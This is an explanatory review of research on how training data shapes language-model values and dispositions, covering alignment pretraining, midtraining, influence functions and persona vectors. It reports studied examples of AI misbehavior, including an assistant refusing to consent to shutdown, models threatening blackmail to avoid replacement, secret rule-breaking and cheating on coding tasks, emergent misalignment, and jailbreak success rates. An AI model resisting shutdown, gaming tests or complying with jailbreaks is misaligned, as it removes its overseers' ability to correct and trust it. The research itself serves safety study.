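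Good data could account for much of the developer and model-specific parts, but so could fine-tuning, specialization or better engineering. The researchers also calculated compute from parameters and tokens, so it includes the amount of training text. The split between their 32% and the remaining 68% therefore doesn't separate the effect of data from that of everything else. Data and these other factors could still have a large combined effect. Among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

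Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. This share reflects the wide range of compute in their data, since the compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period they studied.

### How much varies by chance

Two models with the same data, architecture and size still differ if they are trained with different random seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions become less alike. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

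The convergence described earlier lasts until about step 256 of training, while the models mostly learn how common each word is. Their predictions then diverge until about step 2,000, as the models begin to use context, even though every model's loss keeps falling. The smallest models never converge again and end up about as different from one another as they were before training.

Models trained with different random seeds agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differ more at the end of training than at the start. Because common words make up so much of any text, two models can have nearly the same average loss and still differ on many of the words that carry a sentence's meaning.

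Larger models vary with the random seed too, even when the data order is fixed. *Physics of Language Models* compared eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models with different seeds, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Accuracy differed by up to 4 points on Lambada, 3 on BoolQ and 9 on a test of extracting information from documents. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable.

Averaging over many tests cancels much of this noise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.03 to 0.56 points in the average score on a group of tests, for models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. But some data effects are still hard to detect after averaging. At the smaller size, models trained on random samples from two popular web collections averaged 59.36 and 58.95, a gap no larger than the seed noise. Drawing a different random sample from the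 same collection also moved the average by about as much as changing the seed, even though any coarse description of the composition would be the same for both samples.

An effect can be consistent across random seeds on some tests but not on others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied a short first stage of training on artificial data, using three seeds at 3 billion parameters. For each category of practical tasks, the effect had the same direction with every seed. On a grammar test, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the scores of models trained without the extra stage varied by 1.6 points. With only one seed, a researcher could have concluded either that the extra stage helps grammar or that it harms it.

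Chance in pretraining can also affect the results of later training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that, in one grid of runs, the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well models generalized after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning seed and anything else accounted for the rest. Base models with identical training-set composition can therefore respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. The grid did not vary the training data, so it does not show how the effect of chance compares with that of data.

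A developer can't easily avoid this variation between seeds by looking for good starting weights. The researchers recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds into 90 new pretraining runs. A seed's original result did not predict how well its starting weights would work with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12), or how well its data order would work with other starting weights (0.02). A good result seems to depend on the particular combination, although the researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the apparent interaction could be noise.

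The training recipe affects how much the starting weights matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the starting weights in image classifiers. With a basic optimizer and a low learning rate, average test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Training for far longer did not remove the difference. With Adam, an optimizer from the family that most language-model developers use, the range was 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned version of the basic optimizer it disappeared. These figures are averages over ten seeds, so they show the effect of the starting weights' size, not whether a better recipe would remove the differences between seeds in language models.

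### Why 98% of word-level behavior says little about dispositions

One result seems to leave almost nothing for architecture or chance to explain. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that three simple text statistics explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models assign to words. They tested over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers, Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent network.

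The first statistic is how common a word is. The second is how often it follows the previous four words in a large collection of text, so "mat" scores highly after "cat sat on the". The third is how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. A linear regression combined the three to predict each word's log probability in ordinary sentences that none of the models had trained on.

The 98% is a peak from early in training. Each model's fit peaked at between 86% and 98%, when its predictions followed word frequency most closely and it had learned little else. The fit then fell as the models learned to use context. It fell furthest for the largest models, though it stayed above 50% even for them. Their drop came during the same period in which they began to outperform smaller models on standard benchmarks.

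The result also depends little on what a model trained on. Word counts from the OpenWebText collection explained the predictions of models trained on the Pile about as well as counts from the Pile itself, and vice versa. The statistics mainly capture features of English common to any large collection. They would therefore be little help in predicting how models trained on two different collections would differ, which a forecast from training-set composition has to do.

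Agreement between models at this level can be misleading too. Michaelov and colleagues trained a group of smaller models in parallel on the same text, and the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onward, across both seeds and architectures. Fehlauer's team found that models with different seeds grew less alike during roughly the same part of training. These findings can both hold because every competent model gives "the" a much higher probability than "sofa", and large differences like this, which the models share, keep the correlation high even when the models disagree about many individual words.

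A disposition may show up in only a few words. Suppose the natural logarithms of word probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 and so a variance of 9. Suppose also that one word in a thousand is the first word of a reply to a harmful request, and that a change in training raises the probability that the model opens with a refusal from 4% to 80%. The logarithm rises by about 3 at those words. If the three statistics account for none of this rise, it adds $0.001\times 3^2=0.009$ to the unexplained variance, which is 0.1% of the total. The share explained would drop from 98% to about 97.9%, although the model now refuses most harmful requests instead of almost none.

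The sentences in the study also make such differences hard to see. They came from web pages, the researchers screened out those likely to be toxic, and the models had no post-training. None of the words measured was a reply to a user who wanted flattery or help with something dangerous. How often a model flatters, refuses or deceives also depends on later choices, including the base model and the learning rate in fine-tuning. To find out how much depends on data, researchers have to train models on different data and compare how often each one does these things.

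## Does the content of pretraining data shift a model's values?

Web text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction about murderous robots to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will behave like the AIs portrayed there when it later has to answer as an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the aims of the people responsible for the model. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea on four models whose training data differed in the text about AI.

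### Four models with different text about AI

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a keyword filter removed nearly all text about AI, along with text about other intelligent beings behaving badly. The filter removed about 9% of the data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

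The remaining two models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The documents were news articles, research papers, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and generated synthetic documents to match each one. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and generated no documents for them. They then put all four models through the same SFT and DPO and repeated the test, this time with a system prompt (standing instructions) that described the model as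 helpful, honest and harmless. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI | Matched questions, base model | Unmatched questions, base model | Matched questions, post-trained | Unmatched questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
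| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

### How predictable were the effects?

In the base models, the effects mostly went in the expected direction, but their sizes were unexpected. Aligned examples lowered the misalignment rate on matched questions by 36 percentage points, while a similar amount of misaligned examples raised it by only 6 points and made no difference on unmatched questions. The starting rate of 45% left more room to rise than to fall, so a limit on the scores can't explain the asymmetry.

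Adding good portrayals of AI also worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the model given the added examples was still trained on all the ordinary text about dangerous AI. A forecast based on the amount of negative text would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% are both close to that, so neither shows a clear tendency toward or away from misbehavior, while 9% shows a strong tendency away from it.

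Post-training then moved the model trained on misaligned examples from worst to second best, with a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model. Predicting the order of the four post-trained models from their base versions would have got two of the six pairs wrong. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

Misaligned text added late in training led to more misalignment after post-training than a larger amount spread over the whole of training. The team also trained models with synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens after it. These models trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the main ones. With misaligned examples, the late additions led to misalignment rates of 67% and 74% in the base models, and 42% and 43% after post-training. The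 main model trained on misaligned examples had about half that post-training rate, despite seeing eleven times as much misaligned text. Ranking the three models by the amount of misaligned text would therefore have wrongly predicted that the main model would be the most misaligned after post-training.

Timing mattered less for aligned examples. The team trained six models on either filtered or unfiltered text, adding the aligned examples early or late. All six chose the misaligned option on matched questions less than 10% of the time before post-training and 7% to 14% of the time after it.

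### Testing the evidence

Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, and the researchers ran each condition only once. Their standard errors of up to about 2 points reflect rewording of the questions but not differences between seeds, so nobody can calculate a noise ceiling for these results. The six models trained with aligned examples partly make up for the lack of repeated runs, although some share a pretraining run. After post-training, all six beat the unfiltered model by about 20 points or more, which is very unlikely to be chance. The 6-point rise from misaligned examples could be chance, and the evidence for the reversal after post-training comes from a single model.

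The experiment also tested too few amounts of synthetic text to fit a curve like those for mixtures, and whenever the amount changed, the timing changed too.

A more serious worry is that the documents resemble the test. The team generated about 2,800 documents for each matched question. The unmatched questions had no documents of their own, but they covered similar risks in the same two-option format. Less closely matched text had much less effect than the scenario documents, including around 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion. Both the novels and the scenario documents portray AI positively, so anyone who predicted a model's values by counting positive portrayals would have expected both to work.

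The effects were also fairly narrow. On a standard personality questionnaire, the base models differed little on the five main traits. They did differ on darker traits such as Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of that difference. Aligned examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. O'Brien, a member of the team, has since described "modestly positive results" from a different pretraining method aimed at that problem, but does not consider it ready for production.

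Other differences in data and post-training can matter about as much for these scores as the text about AI does. The researchers also tested three public models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the matched questions with the same system prompt. Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned option 19%, 8% and 13% of the time, respectively. None of their developers had added these synthetic documents, yet OLMo 2 chose the misaligned option slightly less often than the main model with aligned examples.

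### From two-option questions to behavior

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examines whether a model's ability to choose the better of two written options carries over to behaving well when no options are listed, which is much harder. The researchers midtrained two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, one on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from the earlier study and the other on 340 million tokens of the misaligned documents. A third version skipped this step. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as math and coding, but no safety training.

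On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On seven tests of chat behavior, the models trained on aligned or misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. All three had about the same average score on tests where they worked as agents and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

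OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help, however the AI in them behaves, because they make alignment a more prominent subject for the model. That would fit the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that misaligned examples improved the model, but not its finding that misaligned documents did harm when they came late in training, as they did in OpenAI's runs. The two studies may disagree because they used different post-training.

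OpenAI's test was limited to one run per condition and one amount of text, and the researchers note that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But it is the closest thing to a replication, and it suggests that the two-option scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation or as an agent.

### A few fine-tuning examples can reverse the effect

Post-training in these two studies was not designed to oppose the values in the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a small amount of post-training does oppose them. In its invented world, a dispatcher chooses a ship for each trading run. Some models were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which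 both motives lead to the same choice.

The charter-trained version of the largest model (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the motives conflict. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit above the charter lowered the rate to 13%. In conversation, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so a questionnaire about their values would not have revealed the change.

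Baines and colleagues also varied the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, so their study tests the effect of data quantity much more fully than *Alignment Pretraining* does. Across three models, changing the fine-tuning examples moved behavior more than even large changes in midtraining did. A forecast based on complete knowledge of the midtraining data, but not the 164 fine-tuning examples, would have been off by 77 points.

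Midtraining did have some effect on rules that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the seven rules, midtraining on the full charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Compliance was still far from reliable. The charter is also fictional, so a preference for it has no support in the rest of the pretraining data and may be easier to override than honesty or kindness.

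Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that link good outcomes with attention to animal welfare. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test judged by another language model. A version trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs about animals scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether documents work better than dialogue.

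The lead shrank to 48% versus 42% after 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction-following, and disappeared after 5,000, when both scores were about 52%. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, the effect of aligned documents survived more than 2 million SFT examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that had already become an assistant. But in another of their experiments, which started from a base model, ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced the model's concern for animals. The amount of text may also explain the difference. They used about 5 million tokens of documents, a hundredth of the amount in even the late additions in *Alignment Pretraining*.

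Their results also show that a score can depend on details that a description of the data would leave out, such as which model wrote the documents. They gave three language models the same templates for writing the documents. Training on the output of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 47%, compared with 37% for Grok-4-Fast and 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be chance.

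### The same text at a different time

The timing results in *Alignment Pretraining* are hard to interpret because the models given the documents early were also given far more of them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount fixed in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out the values an assistant should have, and inserted comments based on it into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training data.

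One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only at the end. Both learned from the same set of tokens, though the second also processed the annotated documents again as context. All the models then had the same fine-tuning on conversations written in one assistant's voice.

The early model followed the constitution more closely. On two-option moral dilemmas that the training data did not target, it chose the risky option 19 points less often than the late model. The researchers also used the models' choices to rank 16 values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the early model, and learning and creativity for the late one. But the late model resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers at least as well as the early model did.

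These models have nearly identical training-set composition, yet they rank values differently. If the result holds up, forecasting a model's values requires knowing the order of its training data as well as the content. The main caveat is again that the training runs weren't repeated with different seeds. However, a third model, trained on the comments both early and late, showed a similar pattern to the model trained on them early, which makes a fluke less likely.

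The effect on dilemmas was much larger in the larger experiment. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the early model scored about 4 points higher than the late one and about 2 points higher than a model trained without comments. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, those gaps were 19 and 18 points. A developer who used the smaller run as a proxy would have concluded that the comments hardly mattered, though two sizes are too few to show whether the trend continues.

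The benefit also depended on post-training and on the form of the comments. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning responses with the original ones from public data sets, which were not written in the assistant's voice, the advantage of early training on the dilemmas largely disappeared. When the comments were rewritten in the third person or replaced with summaries, the smaller models followed the constitution only about as well as a model trained without comments.

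### Ordinary text and inherited values

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the documents to change a model's values. A developer choosing between legal text and novels, for example, would want to know whether ordinary text also changes a model's values. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 combinations of sources, such as court opinions, classic literature and medical papers, using about 69 million tokens for each combination. They then gave each model a 1,000-item personality test and concluded that features of the training text cause particular traits.

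The data do not support this claim. The test scores answers from 1 to 5, so a model that answered at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The original model's averages on the five traits ranged from 3.07 to 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44, so its answers are hard to distinguish from random ones. All 11 further-trained models scored lower on extraversion than the original, whatever they had trained on, so much of that shift probably comes from further training itself. The paper names imperative sentences as a driver of extraversion, but across the 11 models in its tables, the correlation between imperative sentences and extraversion is about −0.3.

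Reward models provide better evidence that models carry some values over from pretraining. Developers train them on human preferences to score another model's responses, usually starting from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

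Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any post-training.

To test whether preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In their experiments, largely closing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Two reward models from another team still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

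In earlier work, the group attributed 27% of the variance in how differently the ten reward models ranked words to the choice of base model. Pretraining data may explain all or only part of that share, because Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Separating these effects would require base models that differ only in their ordinary text. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Alignment Pretraining* come closest. Removing the text about AI lowered the misalignment rate on matched questions by 14 points in the base model but by only 6 points after post-training, with a single run per condition.

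## Can a disposition be traced to the examples that caused it?

A developer who finds that a model flatters users, or helps with requests it should refuse, would like to know which training examples are responsible. To trace this with influence functions, the developer needs an output with a gradient, such as the loss on one test answer. A disposition shows up across many situations, so the developer first has to turn it into a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A judge's rating of how flattering a reply sounds won't work, because it has no gradient.

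The simplest substitute is the log probability of a response that shows the trait. But this is a sum over tokens, and most of the tokens may have nothing to do with the trait. Suppose a model answers a question about bread in 100 tokens, five of which flatter the user. The other 95 are about flour and yeast, so a training text about baking can easily score higher than a flattering reply about tax law. Averaging over responses on many subjects helps, since the subjects vary while the trait stays the same. But the average also keeps anything else the responses share, such as a stock opening phrase.

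### What influenced an answer about being shut down

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues found matches in both wording and meaning. In one test dialogue, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant declines, saying it enjoys living and learning. The researchers searched for the pretraining text that most increased the probability of this reply.

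For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both share the dialogue's theme of wanting to go on living but few of its words. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that the top English texts influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the dialogue, more strongly in larger models.

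This does not show that the model learned to resist shutdown from Hal. The influence on ordinary replies is spread over many texts, and even the top ones contribute little. By contrast, when a model recites a famous passage such as the Gettysburg Address, the 100 most influential texts all contain near-copies of it. Grosse and colleagues could also search only a fraction of the pretraining data. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence on pretrained models, which leaves out whatever fine-tuning contributed. They did not check the result by retraining, so nobody knows whether a model that had never read about Hal would have agreed to be shut down.

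Larger models don't always give more abstract matches. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looked for the training text behind a model's statements of how sure it is. For two of three OLMo models, the most influential example was usually a pretraining text about confidence. For the third, OLMo 2 7B, it was most often a text about the question's subject, even though one of the other two models was no larger.

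### Scoring examples against a trait

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the probability of a response with a direction in the model's activations. A direction associated with a character trait is called a persona vector. One way to find it is to average the activations on responses that show the trait and subtract the average on responses that don't.

Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer while the model processes a test response $x$, and let $v$ be the direction for the trait. The method sets the output to

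$$\phi=v\cdot a(x)$$

and keeps the rest of the influence formula. A training example then scores highly if training on it would push the activations further along $v$. The method still needs test responses, but it no longer asks what made each of their words more likely.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on the broad misbehavior known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four data sets. Half of each data set was harmless, and the other half was bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or faulty solutions to math problems. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

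Removing the top-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait scores. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full data set and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits. However, the main comparison was between removing the most and the least influential examples, which naturally gives a larger gap than comparing with random removal.

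The matches from Concept Influence also looked more relevant. One fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to text about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. Both took a little under 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples. Two approximations are faster because they skip the gradients. The vector filter measures how far the activations on a training response point along $v$, and it took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster. Projection difference makes the same measurement after subtracting the activations on the response the model would have given anyway, and it took 142 seconds, about 8 times faster.

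The subtraction can change the ranking. Suppose one training response measures 4 along the evil direction and the model's own response to the same prompt measures 3, a difference of 1. For a second example, the training response measures 2 and the model's own measures 0, a difference of 2. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the model would learn more from the second. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, where nothing in the text looks evil.

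On real conversations written by volunteers, though, the vector filter did best. Training a model on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All of these evil scores are low, since the scale runs to 100.

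### Insecure code and the harmful answers that follow

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers that have nothing to do with programming. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the code and the answers have similar gradients, meaning that training on either would move the model's parameters in similar directions. For 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, they measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on the insecure code.

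The measure, AUC, is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, and only 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. Before the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, it was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The connection is therefore strong in one model and weak in the other, and mostly absent until the model has become misaligned, so a developer could not have used it to predict the misalignment.

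The result may also partly reflect familiarity. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and they had generated the harmful answers themselves. Gradients might be more alike for text to which a model already assigns high probability, regardless of its subject. Using another model's harmful answers removes part of this problem, but the results were mixed. Mistral's gradients still separated the two kinds of code when the answers came from Qwen (0.832). Qwen's gradients with Mistral's answers gave 0.247, which means secure code looked more closely related to the harmful answers about three-quarters of the time.

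### Does removing the top-ranked examples beat random removal?

A high score shows that an example resembles the bad behavior in some respect. To find out whether high-scoring examples affect the behavior, researchers have to remove them, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number of random examples. The comparison is necessary because training on less data can change behavior by itself.

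Reddy and colleagues made this comparison on Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses and trained three small models on the rest, with three seeds each. They then attacked the models by searching for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Compared with training on the full set, the attacks' success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama, and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing examples at random worked less well for all three models, as did removing the examples that a language model judged most unsafe.

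Removing more examples did not always help. For Llama, the success rate fell steadily to 30% as the share removed rose to 20%, then climbed back to 39% at 40% removed. Some of the removed examples were refusals of harmful requests, probably because they concern the same subjects as unsafe responses, so a large cut may also remove examples that train the model to be safe. A developer could not have determined from the ranking alone how many examples to remove.

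Results are much worse for many everyday dispositions. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned a midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviors, including refusing harmful requests, leaning liberal, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

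Refusal was the only behavior for which targeted removal clearly worked better than random removal. Fewer than about 50 of the 25,000 examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid," yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for that behavior did not make the model say it any less.

The methods do work in some cases. Rosser and Lee also tried them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless examples. The table shows the results of using each method to remove half of the mixture. The probe is a simple classifier that works on the model's activations.

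| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Removing the examples flagged by influence functions reduced misalignment only slightly more than removing examples at random, even though it took out 1,230 more of the risky examples. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than influence functions but left half as much misalignment. The examples it removed may have been more harmful, although differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

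Rosser and Lee suspect that the behaviors that resisted removal came mostly from midtraining, not fine-tuning. During midtraining, the model had already seen a lot of text written in the style of an assistant, and almost any fine-tuning may be enough to make it act like that assistant. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviors, which supports this explanation. It did not increase refusal, but adding back the examples ranked highest for refusal did. If Rosser and Lee are right, no small set of fine-tuning examples caused the liberal lean, and ranking those examples would not reveal its source in the midtraining data.

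Their experiment used only about 1% of the usual fine-tuning data and 100 test questions per behavior, so a larger one might find modest effects that this one missed. Their result is still strong evidence against expecting a rare phrase to come from the few fine-tuning examples that contain it.

### Changing what the examples teach

Luo and colleagues changed how often models declined unanswerable questions by rewriting the responses in influential examples, while deleting or reweighting the same examples had little effect. They measured this disposition by a model's average log probability of declining to answer 300 such questions. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples at each end of the influence ranking. The pattern was the same in four models from three families.

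Rewriting the responses to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give answers made the models decline less often. The gains were mostly on the kinds of unanswerable question used for the ranking, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer questions in general.

They repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives safety scores on two collections of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The influential examples here are the ones predicted to strengthen refusal.

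| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 79 | 79 | 84 | 84 |
| Deleted | 78 | 76 | 83 | 81 |
| Weight doubled | 78 | 79 | 82 | 85 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 88 | 80 | 86 | 84 |
| Rewritten to comply | 33 | 35 | 42 | 63 |

Selecting examples by influence clearly helped in some cases. But rewriting random examples to comply reduced safety on WildJailbreak almost as much as rewriting the influential ones. Much of the effect there therefore came from the new responses. Rewriting examples to refuse lowered the score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 52 to 25.

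These results indicate that influence scores are more useful for steering a model than for explaining it. If new responses to certain prompts change a disposition, those prompts are good places to intervene. But that doesn't show that the original responses caused the disposition, and the weak effects of deleting them suggest that they mostly didn't.

The failure to change refusal by deleting examples may not conflict with Rosser and Lee's success, because Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% of the examples and chose them with influence functions, the weakest of the targeted methods in the test on financial advice. Rosser and Lee removed up to ten times that share and got their best results from probes and judges.

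### Why did the opposing examples lose?

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), followed the values of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through post-training. In a longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*, they object that ranking training examples by their influence on a behavior explains less than it seems to. After DPO, the model had begun to validate the beliefs of a user with symptoms of psychosis. In the highest-ranked training pair, the preferred response complied with a request and the rejected one refused it, but in the lowest-ranked pair, the refusal was preferred. Every behavior has a most and a least influential example, so finding them does not explain why the model learned from the first and not the second.

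The objection is especially strong for influence functions. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores for any output do too. Because the total is zero whether the model always complies or never does, it can't show which of these the model does. The individual scores can still show which examples most strongly favor or oppose compliance.

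Sun and colleagues accept that removing the top-ranked examples and retraining should reduce a problematic behavior, and there is good evidence that it can. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterward, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

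To find the cause, the researchers took prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with after it, and averaged the difference in activations between the two responses. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected responses aligned with that average. The top-ranked pairs were responses to harmful requests, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused.

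Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut harmful responses by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by gradients or by a language-model judge cut them by less, although those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in math performance. Twenty language models had written the responses in the data, and leaving out the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%.

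The repair worked even though the data also contained pairs that taught refusal. A developer can reduce the influence of the pairs that taught harmful responses without knowing why they outweighed the pairs that taught refusal. But Xiao and Aranguri built their ranking from harmful responses the trained model had already given, so the method could find the cause of this fault only after someone had noticed it.

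## Can changes in values be forecast before training?

To prevent a fault like the one in OLMo 2, a developer has to forecast it before training, from the new data and the current model. Most attempts find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, measure how far the new data lies in that direction, and use the result to forecast how the trait will change.

### Turning activations into a forecast

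Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the direction for flattery, for example, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to flatter the user and one to be frank. A judge model discards answers that make no sense or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector is again the difference in average activations between the two sets,

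$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}.$$

To test whether the direction $v$ affects the trait, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If it does, the answers become more flattering.

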